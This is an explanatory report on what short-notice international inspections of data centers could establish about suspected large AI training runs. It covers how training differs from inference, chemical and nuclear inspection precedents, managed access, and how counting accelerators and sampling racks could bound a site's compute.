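# What a short-notice inspection of a data center could establish about a suspected AI training run

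## What a training run is and what inspectors would be asked

A short-notice inspection is a visit to a named site that begins hours or a few days after the inspecting side announces it. Arms-control agreements have provided for such visits for decades, and researchers now propose them for data centers, the buildings where companies and governments train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The largest AI models need thousands of specialized chips, which an inspector can physically examine. There is no public record of such an inspection at a data center under an arms agreement.

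Suppose a government suspects that a data center abroad is secretly training a large model. It asks the state where the data center is located (the host state) to let inspectors in within days. The company or agency that runs the data center (the operator) replies that the chips are only used to serve customers. How much inspectors could establish depends first on what a training run physically is.

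### How a training run works

A current AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Inference is the use of a finished model: a computer breaks the user's text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses the weights to calculate the next token, then the one after that. Training is the computation that sets the weights or changes them later. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both run on accelerators, which are chips built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs.

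The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it performs. Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. No real job keeps a chip at its peak speed, and the fraction of peak speed a job achieves is called its utilization.

A training run proceeds in steps. In each step, the accelerators pass a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and then work backwards to find how a small change in each weight would have improved the predictions (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, which has one number per weight. The software then adjusts every weight slightly, and the next step begins. Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that a backward pass takes about twice as much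 arithmetic as a forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on it.

The largest models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). One accelerator with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second would need more than three hundred years to do this, so engineers divide the work among many. The weights do not fit into a single chip's memory, so a group of accelerators holds each copy of the model. Many such groups process different slices of the batch at once, then must pool their gradients before the weights can change. Each step therefore has a phase of heavy computing and a phase of communication, and the cycle repeats about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). At each step,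 the other chips have to wait for the slowest one. A frontier run lasts days to months.

Hardware fails often at this scale, so the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume, either on the same machines or on suitable ones elsewhere. A checkpoint is small compared with the equipment that produced it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A full checkpoint is several times bigger because it also includes the training software's bookkeeping.

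Which training runs are forbidden would depend on the agreement, and none is in force. The most specific draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would cover models well below the frontier. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly published weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Other proposals address larger runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which is closer to the kind of run at issue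 here.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Any of these rules requires someone to tell training from inference, a task that Scher and colleagues put first in the monitoring of chips. It looks feasible for pre-training, the opening stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous fixed body of text in the lockstep cycle just described. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that large-scale training links thousands of chips over very fast connections, while a few dozen to a few hundred are enough to run a finished model efficiently. Groups of training chips have to exchange gradients, whereas separate groups of inference chips have little to send one another beyond tokens.

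Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pre-training, removes much of this contrast because the model produces a large part of its own training material. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. A controller hands out a batch of tasks, say 500 mathematics problems. The current model attempts each one several times, say 16, which makes 8,000 answers. A checker scores them, for instance by comparing the final result with the correct one or by running the program the model wrote. The training software then adjusts the weights to make attempts with better scores more likely and sends the new weights to the machines that write the attempts for the next round.

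Writing attempts is inference. It runs on the same programs that companies use to serve customers, and it takes up most of the time. Gholipour and colleagues measured it at 49% of an average step, or 58% when the answers were longer, and the earlier measurements they collect range from about 70% to over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025), a study of how to speed up this stage, reports 84% for a coding model, 91% for a mathematics model, and more than 95% once answers could run to 32,000 tokens or longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published model family, describes a reasoning model trained with 8 servers updating the weights and 20 writing attempts. The 8 still spent three quarters of their time waiting for attempts to train on.

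These are shares of time and hardware, and the shares of arithmetic are quite different. Generating a token takes one forward pass, while learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or three times as much computation. If the trainer uses every attempt once, the updates account for roughly three quarters of the FLOP. Generation is still slow because it goes token by token, and the accelerators spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. So inspectors who found most of a hall running inference software at low utilization could not rule out training, because that inference might be the larger part of a training run by time and hardware.

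A reinforcement-learning run still differs from a public service. Its requests come in batches from a controller inside the building, rather than from users at all hours. Its answers go to a scoring program and then to the machines that update the weights. The model on the machines generating the answers keeps changing, perhaps after every batch. An inspector with full access to logs, internal traffic and memory could check each of these differences, but one standing in the aisle could not. Scher and Thiergart list monitoring weight changes in memory as a possible method, but consider it unclear how anyone would build it or how reliable it would be.

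Some design changes meant to speed up training also weaken the signs of it, though the designers weren't trying to fool inspectors. Many newer systems let generation and updating overlap, so the data hall no longer alternates between the two. One system in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues uses idle accelerators from a customer service to generate training attempts, so the same chips handle both customer inference and training within the same day. In another, fewer than 2% of the weights change at each step, so much less data has to travel between machines.

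Inference can also be mistaken for training. A company that evaluates a finished model on a huge set of test questions overnight is doing inference, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that such bulk work may show a cycle much like that of training.

### Four questions inside one suspicion

"Is this site secretly training a large model?" bundles together four questions, and the evidence for each is different.

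Inspectors would be asked what the site could do. That depends on how many accelerators it has, how fast they are, how they are cabled together, and how much power and cooling the building can supply. All of this equipment is bulky and hard to disguise, and physical evidence is mainly useful for this question. But a site that could train a frontier model could also serve a great many customers, so its capability would not show that it had been used for training.

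Inspectors can measure power draw and network traffic while they are present, but they can only infer from those readings what work the data center is doing. Kimpson and colleagues stress that even a perfect reading of the once-a-second cycle establishes only that there is a periodic schedule, not what the schedule is for. The operator can also change the workload while the inspectors watch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* still lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things that outsiders can verify today or soon. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, because they assume the opponent is a state. A cloud company has many unrelated customers, but a state can act as every customer at once and cut a large job into pieces that look innocent. It could also train less efficiently in order to imitate inference, at an extra cost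 of perhaps 20%, which they expect it could afford. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Board also says that rivals without trust or cooperative access, as in a sudden inspection of a suspected site, would first need more secure hardware and software.

Inspectors would be asked what the data center computed in past months. Electricity and heat leave no physical trace in the building that would identify the computation that used them. The remaining evidence is in staff members' memories and in records such as job logs, stored files, accounts and bills, most of which the operator controls. Wasil and colleagues treat forbidden data centers and forbidden training runs as separate problems, and think inspections could reveal the runs only if the chips themselves kept some form of activity log.

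Inspectors would be asked what the resulting model is for or what it can do. They need the model itself to answer this, because identical data halls can produce a customer-service assistant or a tool for attacking computer networks, using the same chips and the same amount of electricity. Baker and colleagues reduce most rules about AI models to the problem of identifying the models, data and code an operator used so that someone can test them. Testing also has limits, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable to another party.

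### The reference site

This report uses an invented data center, the reference site, as an example. It holds 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits; using fewer digits allows higher speeds). Their combined peak speed is 10^20 FLOP per second. The site draws about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of servers, network and cooling. The suspected training run lasts ninety days. At full peak speed, it would perform just under 8 × 10^26 FLOP, though no real job reaches that ceiling.

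Four explanations could fit what a foreign intelligence service sees from outside:

- The accelerators run finished models for customers and do nothing else.
- A large training run is under way.
- A large run was under way until just before the inspectors arrived, and the operator stopped it or moved it to another site.
- The hall runs many small, unrelated jobs, or stands mostly idle.

Inspectors would probably have trouble telling some activities apart. Serving a model to customers and training one with reinforcement learning use the same machines and software. A hall whose operator halted a training run three days earlier can look a lot like a hall that never had enough work. An operator can also serve customers on part of the hall and train on the rest.

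These ambiguities are also the main reason a suspicious government would want inspectors in the building before it considers force. Scher and colleagues include disrupting forbidden AI projects among their enforcement measures, alongside sanctions and other ordinary pressure. A strike on the reference site would stop a run that was still going there. But if the customer-service explanation were true, the strike would destroy a lawful business and perhaps start a war. If the operator had already moved the run, the strike would wreck the building and miss the checkpoint. A mistaken inspection would do far less harm, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects trusted ways of checking claims about AI to lower the risk of escalation more generally. The government would learn something even from a refusal. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation a state's failure to cooperate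 can support a presumption that it has broken the rules, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

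## How much notice and access inspectors have had, and what is proposed for data centers

No treaty obliges a state to let foreign inspectors into a data center. The best guide to how such a visit would go is therefore the rules states have accepted for other suspect facilities, mainly chemical plants and nuclear sites. Applied to the reference site, those rules would determine how many hours' notice the operator got and what it could cover up once inspectors were inside.

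### Hours of warning

The nearest precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical arms since 1997. A member state that suspects another of a violation can name any site on the suspected state's territory, and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the OPCW must tell the host state which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the team lands. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of the landing and let it in within 108 hours. Much of that time is for negotiating the perimeter, which can take up to 24 hours at the airport and another 72 at the site. If the two sides still disagree, the host's perimeter stands, but it must enclose everything the accusing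 state asked for. The inspection itself can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, lists these limits hour by hour from when the inspectors land. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that would escort them. Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses all its time has 120 hours, or five days, between hearing of the inspection and an inspector entering an undeclared site. For a declared chemical plant, the wait is 39 hours, or 51 if the host proposes a different perimeter. That gap alone would be a reason for a future AI treaty to make operators declare every large data center, including those doing nothing forbidden.

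Nuclear inspectors can give less notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) collects the texts it works under. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that widens the agency's access, requires at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already visiting a site can see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under the older basic agreements, the agency usually gives a week's notice of a routine inspection, but it may carry out some without notice.

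The table counts hours from when the host state is told of the inspection. The chemical figures assume the minimum notice and a host that takes all the time it is allowed. The nuclear figures are the earliest times inspectors could arrive.

| Inspection | Team at the site | Team inside | Inspection over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, undeclared site | by hour 48 | by hour 120 | by hour 204 |
| Chemical, declared site | by hour 36 to 48 | by hour 39 to 51 | by hour 123 to 135 |
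| Nuclear, Additional Protocol | from hour 24 | from hour 24 | no fixed limit |
| Nuclear, another building during a visit | from hour 2 | from hour 2 | no fixed limit |

Nuclear inspectors can wait longer for access than the notice period suggests. They may enter only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so notice given at 4 p.m. on a Friday could delay entry until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours later. Data centers run around the clock, so a treaty covering them would have to define working hours or drop the rule. When the agency has a question about a state's declarations, it must also normally let the state explain before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Asking the question therefore warns the state that inspectors may come. The state must also have accepted the individual inspectors beforehand, with up to three months to reject a name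 and a month to issue a visa.

The convention has rules for monitoring what leaves a site in the meantime, but they are suited to drums moved by truck. The host must start recording vehicles at the exits within 12 hours of the team landing, so recording may not begin until a full day after the notice. Inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter and may look inside departing vehicles, but they may not search private cars or people leaving the site. An employee could therefore carry a model out on a hard drive in a bag without anyone breaking a rule. The exit rules also don't cover data cables.

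The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, provides for much slower inspections. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each state to choose points of entry from which a team can reach any inspection area within 24 hours. The text in Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) allows up to 40 people to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for as long as 60 days, with a possible 70 more. The search can take weeks because the site of an underground explosion can't be moved.

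Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors continuously at one of the other's factories, which removed the problem of notice at those sites. Thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

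### What the host may cover up

Once inspectors arrive, they negotiate with the host over what they may see. Arms-control treaties call this managed access. The host may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation, as long as the inspectors can still check the accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data.

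Logging off the computers hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, because they can still take a sample from a pipe, but in a data center the computers are most of the evidence. If a data center treaty copied these clauses word for word, the host could lead inspectors past 100,000 covered machines with nobody logged in.

A host that withholds something must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withholds is unrelated to the accusation, and it may not use national security as a pretext for hiding a breach. But the rules' examples of how to do this are lifting part of a shroud and letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway, neither of which would reveal what a chip is computing.

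One clause looks worth copying for data centers. It lets the host insist that a chemical analysis reveal only whether substances on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present, so inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. This is harder to do for AI, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, because inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A limit on training compute comes closer to a list, since whether a run used more than 10^24 FLOP is a yes-or-no question. But the records needed to answer it contain much more information than the answer.

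The Additional Protocol is firmer about managed access, which must not stop the agency from doing what is needed for "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities". But at a place the state never declared, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, by swiping surfaces or collecting soil, to find traces of nuclear material. They may look around and use their instruments only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that cannot let them in at all must try to satisfy them at adjacent locations. Copying this sequence for data centers would make the first step useless, because computation leaves no such traces.

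These regimes also give inspectors no control over the machinery. IAEA inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff; they can only make requests. Under the agency's oldest rules, from the 1960s, it needs an explicit decision by its governing board even to request that a state stop operating a facility. Exit checks under the chemical convention may not unreasonably delay normal work, which at the reference site includes starting jobs, ending them and deleting old files. An AI treaty would need a right to freeze storage from the moment of notice, and its drafters would have little precedent to draw on.

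Domestic law adds further delay in some countries. If an American owner refuses consent to a chemical challenge inspection, the Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, and its terms may change how the inspection is carried out. Inspections under a reciprocal agreement would face the same obstacle at privately owned American data centers.

### Who inspects, and who is willing to ask

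The challenge procedure has rarely or never been used. According to the bureau's bulletin, there had been no challenge inspections by May 2006, nine years after the convention took effect. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention: Venturing into Uncharted Territory* (Greengarden, 2020) examined the option after a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people.

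One explanation, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that states leave the right unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, which Russia protected, is consistent with this. But the researchers give no figures for it, and states have other reasons to hold back. The accuser has to describe its concern and the information behind it, which may expose a source. And if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. A government that suspects the reference site would face both difficulties even if the site's owner had no such patron.

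In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and sorted the inspectors into three kinds: states inspecting each other, a new organization created by the treaty, and an existing organization. States inspect each other 95% of the time in bilateral treaties. Multilateral treaties use an organization's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties.

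The tenfold difference is imprecise, since 4.9% of any group within a set of 99 is fewer than five cases. Its direction is still plausible, because two states can manage visits to each other more easily than a hundred can, and a neutral secretariat's finding is harder to dismiss as political. The data describe only what states have signed, so they cannot show which arrangement catches more violations.

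The Chemical Weapons Convention and the protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, the same rule would exclude American and Chinese engineers, who have much of the world's experience in running very large clusters, from any inspection that one country demanded of the other. Hiring engineers from elsewhere would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

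### What the data-center proposals would allow

Researchers have started to adapt these arrangements to AI. Wasil and colleagues listed data-center inspections as a possible tool in 2024, and the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues gives much more detail on who could demand what.

The proposal relies mainly on permanent inspectors. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance to a new technical body and submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute for review. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing before it began. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and for the finished model, and could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

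The draft relies on people who are already on site because a forbidden run could be short. The reference site would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours at full speed, or in about seven at 40% utilization. An operator given the chemical convention's minimum notice could start a forbidden run after hearing of the inspection and finish it before the inspection team landed.

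The draft would also change what inspectors have to prove on a surprise visit. It would prohibit clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The reference site has more than 6,000 times the limit, so if it were unmonitored, the hardware alone would be a violation. The hard task of telling training from inference would arise only at sites that had already accepted monitoring.

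The draft provides for challenge inspections of places suspected of hiding chips, modeled on those in the chemical convention. If it also adopted the convention's timetable, an operator could have up to five days. Getting the inspection approved may be the larger problem. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Under the draft's third article, challenge inspections instead need the approval of its own Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China and whose decisions to act require consensus. On that wording, each of the two countries most likely to be hiding a frontier run could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both to keep collecting intelligence about each other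 independently, which would soften the effect of a veto but would not give inspectors access to the site.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that monitors power-grid data, chip exports and the use of cloud services, with on-site inspections as a second layer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. This addresses the problem of the powerful patron, but it depends on choosing a threshold. Nobody has shown how often an ordinary data center would exceed it, and the researchers leave the calibration, staffing and terms of access for later work.

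No government has accepted any of these obligations. Scher and colleagues themselves judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Whether more assurance costs more secrets

In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defense and security magazine, Daley made the more basic objection that each improvement in AI verification may make another part of the problem worse. Daley imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but not cap them. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong.

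To judge whether a run stayed under the threshold, the secretariat might want to know how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are, and what the workload is. The same information could reveal how fast the inspected country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. If the parties withhold information to prevent this, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better analytical software does not remove this conflict, because software that can detect a hidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including those stored years earlier.

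Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's earlier argument that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's weaknesses, especially where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the technical setup should separate information about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state.

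The usual reply is that new technology lets inspectors verify more while seeing less, for instance through chips that sign statements about their own use without disclosing the training process. Daley accepts that such tools help but thinks the argument considers only one side of the issue. For a short-notice inspection, someone also has to install the tools, and trust them, before the suspicion arises. Scher and colleagues describe this kind of remote attestation as at an early stage and probably possible to circumvent when nobody knows where the chips are.

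Daley's argument is weaker where inspectors can sample. The chemical rules already let a host ask inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. Suppose the reference site has 20 identical halls and a training run occupies ten of them. Inspectors who choose four halls at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the ten, without entering the other sixteen halls. If the run occupies only two halls, the chance falls to 37%. Inspectors looking for a large run therefore need to see only a few halls, and their assurance need not rise in proportion to how much of the site the host exposes.

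The calculation assumes that the operator cannot clear a hall between the choice of where to inspect and the visit, and that inspectors can recognize training once they are inside. The second assumption raises Daley's problem again on a smaller scale, because inspectors would need to examine software, traffic and logs to distinguish training from serving customers. The problem is worse when inspectors ask about past activity. Counting chips for an afternoon reveals little about how a laboratory works, but ninety days of job records could show when its experiments started, how long they lasted and which ones failed.

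## Counting accelerators and estimating the most a site could have trained

A count of the accelerators is one of the easier things for inspectors to ask for because it reveals so little else about the site. They can combine the count with the speed of each chip and how long the chips have been running to calculate the most training the site could have done. That maximum may be low enough to dismiss the accusation against a small site, but for a site with 100,000 accelerators it mainly shows how much computing the operator has to explain.

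### From the floor plan to the serial number

Inspectors would start by asking for a floor plan and a list of what every rack contains. A rack is a cabinet, often about two meters tall, that holds a stack of servers. The inspectors would then walk through the halls to check that the racks match the plan. Suppose the reference site has 2,500 racks of AI servers, 125 in each of its 20 halls. With five servers in each rack and eight accelerators in each server, the site would have 100,000 accelerators.

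A rack count is of little use until inspectors have opened a few racks, because their contents vary so much. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. About 1,390 of those racks would hold as many accelerators as the reference site's 2,500 racks.

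At each rack they open, inspectors count the servers, then ask a technician to pull one out and remove the lid so they can see the chips. Identifying the chip model correctly matters more than getting an exact count. Missing a thousand accelerators at the reference site would put the total off by only 1%, while mistaking Nvidia's B200 for its older H100 would lead inspectors to underestimate that chip's speed by more than half.

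A serial number links a piece of equipment to its history. Bloomberg reporters used one to identify a rack without access to the building. A Shanghai company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filings gave its serial number. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the rack was a GB300 NVL72 made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Shipping that model to China requires a US license. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought the rack. A few days later, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), the company said it was a licensed sample that it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. How the rack got from there to Shanghai is still unconfirmed. Inspectors with a right to see manufacturers' sales records could learn the first buyer at once, but they might also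 be unable to trace where the equipment went after that sale.

Inspectors would next compare the serial numbers they found with the operator's purchase orders, the manufacturers' shipping lists and customs records. They would need to look both for accelerators that aren't in the records, which may have been smuggled, and for recorded accelerators they didn't find, which may be in a room they haven't seen.

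Searching customs records for the word "accelerator" can miss chips shipped under another description. *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* (IBTimes UK) reports that a second company at the same Shanghai site received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, described as "storage chassis". The company also disclosed that it had 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips there, but its documents gave no serial numbers, so outsiders can't check whether the shipment contained those servers. In an American case, a Houston-area man pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said the shipping papers would describe them as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025).

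The last step is to look for rooms missing from the floor plan. Inspectors can measure the building from outside and compare it with the plan, then follow the large power cables and cooling pipes to where they end. Electricity use is a rough cross-check, since a building that draws far more power than its declared chips need must contain something else.

### From a count to a ceiling

The calculation is a single multiplication:

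maximum compute = accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds in service

The reference site's 100,000 accelerators each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, together they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or about 3.1 × 10^26 over ninety days.

Forty percent utilization is a reasonable assumption for pre-training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43% for a 405-billion-weight model trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Google's *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports 46%, and ByteDance's *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 55% on 12,288 chips. Reinforcement learning would probably have lower utilization, because generating attempts uses the chips' arithmetic capacity poorly.

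Meta's run can also be used to check the formula. The run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 16,384 H100s about 68 days at 40% utilization. That is consistent with Meta's account, which lists 466 interruptions over a 54-day portion of the run. Interruptions affect the last term of the formula because a chip waiting for a restart isn't in service.

The other terms are less certain than they look. Peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Many accelerators work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. An operator who did the same could double the total if utilization didn't fall. Inspectors can't tell from a chip which precision a past job used, so a compute limit would need a rule for counting low-precision operations.

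If the site has several types of chip, inspectors do the multiplication for each type and add the results. If half the accelerators at the reference site were an older model with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the total would fall to 65% of the original figure. A single run might achieve even less, because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones at every step unless the engineers give the slow ones less work.

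The date the chips went into service can matter as much as their number. If half of them only started work on day 60 of a ninety-day period, the most computing the site could have done falls by a third. Inspectors can't tell this date by looking at a chip, so they would need delivery notes, installation records or electricity bills.

| Assumption | FLOP in ninety days |
|---|---|
| 40% utilization, 16-bit arithmetic, all chips running throughout | 3.1 × 10^26 |
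| 30% utilization | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 55% utilization | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips an older, slower model | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips running only from day 60 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is about three times the lowest, and which one inspectors should use depends on what they want to claim. To clear a site, they need the most generous assumptions about what it could do, so that the calculation gives a true upper limit. They should use the most pessimistic assumptions if they want to say that the site could have trained a particular model.

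For the reference site, the choice hardly matters, because even the lowest figure exceeds the thresholds in current law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies above 10^26 FLOP. Both laws impose duties on developers without banning large runs, whereas the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.

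Comparison with the newest models is harder because most training compute figures for leading closed models are outsiders' estimates. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and such secrecy has been normal since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one of the largest of these estimates. The reference site would have needed nearly five months to perform that much computation.

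| Training compute | What it corresponds to | Time at the reference site | Accelerators needed to reach it in ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 7 hours | 320 |
| 10^25 | EU threshold | 3 days | 3,200 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 11 days | 12,000 |
| 10^26 | California threshold | 29 days | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 145 days | 161,000 |

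The last column shows where a count is most useful. If an agreement banned runs above 10^26 FLOP and inspectors found 5,000 accelerators that had been in service for ninety days, they could rule out such a run on this hardware alone in that time. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at 55% utilization, the accelerators would have fallen well short of the limit. At the 10^24 FLOP limit, a few hundred accelerators are enough for a banned run, so inspectors could clear very few AI data centers by counting.

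A US export rule from November 2026, meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, sets a simpler limit based on computing speed, regardless of how long the chips run. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the threshold is 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" for a single data center or several linked ones. US export rules calculate this score by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each accelerator at the reference site scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold, and the whole site has more than 130 times that score.

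Inspectors can use this measure without knowing which precision the operator used, because twice the speed at half the number of bits gives the same score. They also don't need to know when the chips started work or how busy they were. However, the score describes only what a site could do from now on. At 40% utilization, 750 such accelerators would take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and their score would stay the same throughout.

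### How many racks to open

Opening all 2,500 racks would take a long time, so inspectors would probably open a random sample. Let f be the share of racks whose contents differ from the operator's list. The chance that one randomly chosen rack is honest is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all are is about (1 − f)^n. If inspectors accept a chance β of missing every false rack, they need to open

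n ≈ ln(β) / ln(1 − f)

racks, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5% chance of missing them all, they need 59 racks if 5% are false and 299 if 1% are. The formula slightly overstates the work at a site of limited size, because inspectors never open the same rack twice. At the reference site, about 281 racks would do for the 1% case.

If 5% or more of the racks had been false, inspectors would very likely have found at least one in a sample of 59. A clean sample therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the operator is honest. A smaller share of false racks could still go undetected, and at a large site even a small share can hold many accelerators. One percent of the reference site is 25 racks, or 1,000 accelerators, which could perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, three times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Nine racks would be enough to exceed that limit,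 and inspectors would have to open about 700 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

The number of racks inspectors need to open barely depends on the size of the site. Opening 59 racks would also test for 5% deception at a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, which could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk. But at that size, 5% would be 125,000 chips, more than the entire reference site holds. Agreements that set a fixed percentage would therefore let operators of the largest sites hide the most chips.

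Sampling also assumes that inspectors recognize a false rack when they open it. They may not if they check only one of its five servers. Suppose an operator has falsified one server in each of 125 racks, or 5% of the racks. An inspector who opens one of those racks has only a one-in-five chance of checking the false server, so the sample has to grow from 59 racks to 299 to keep the same chance of detection.

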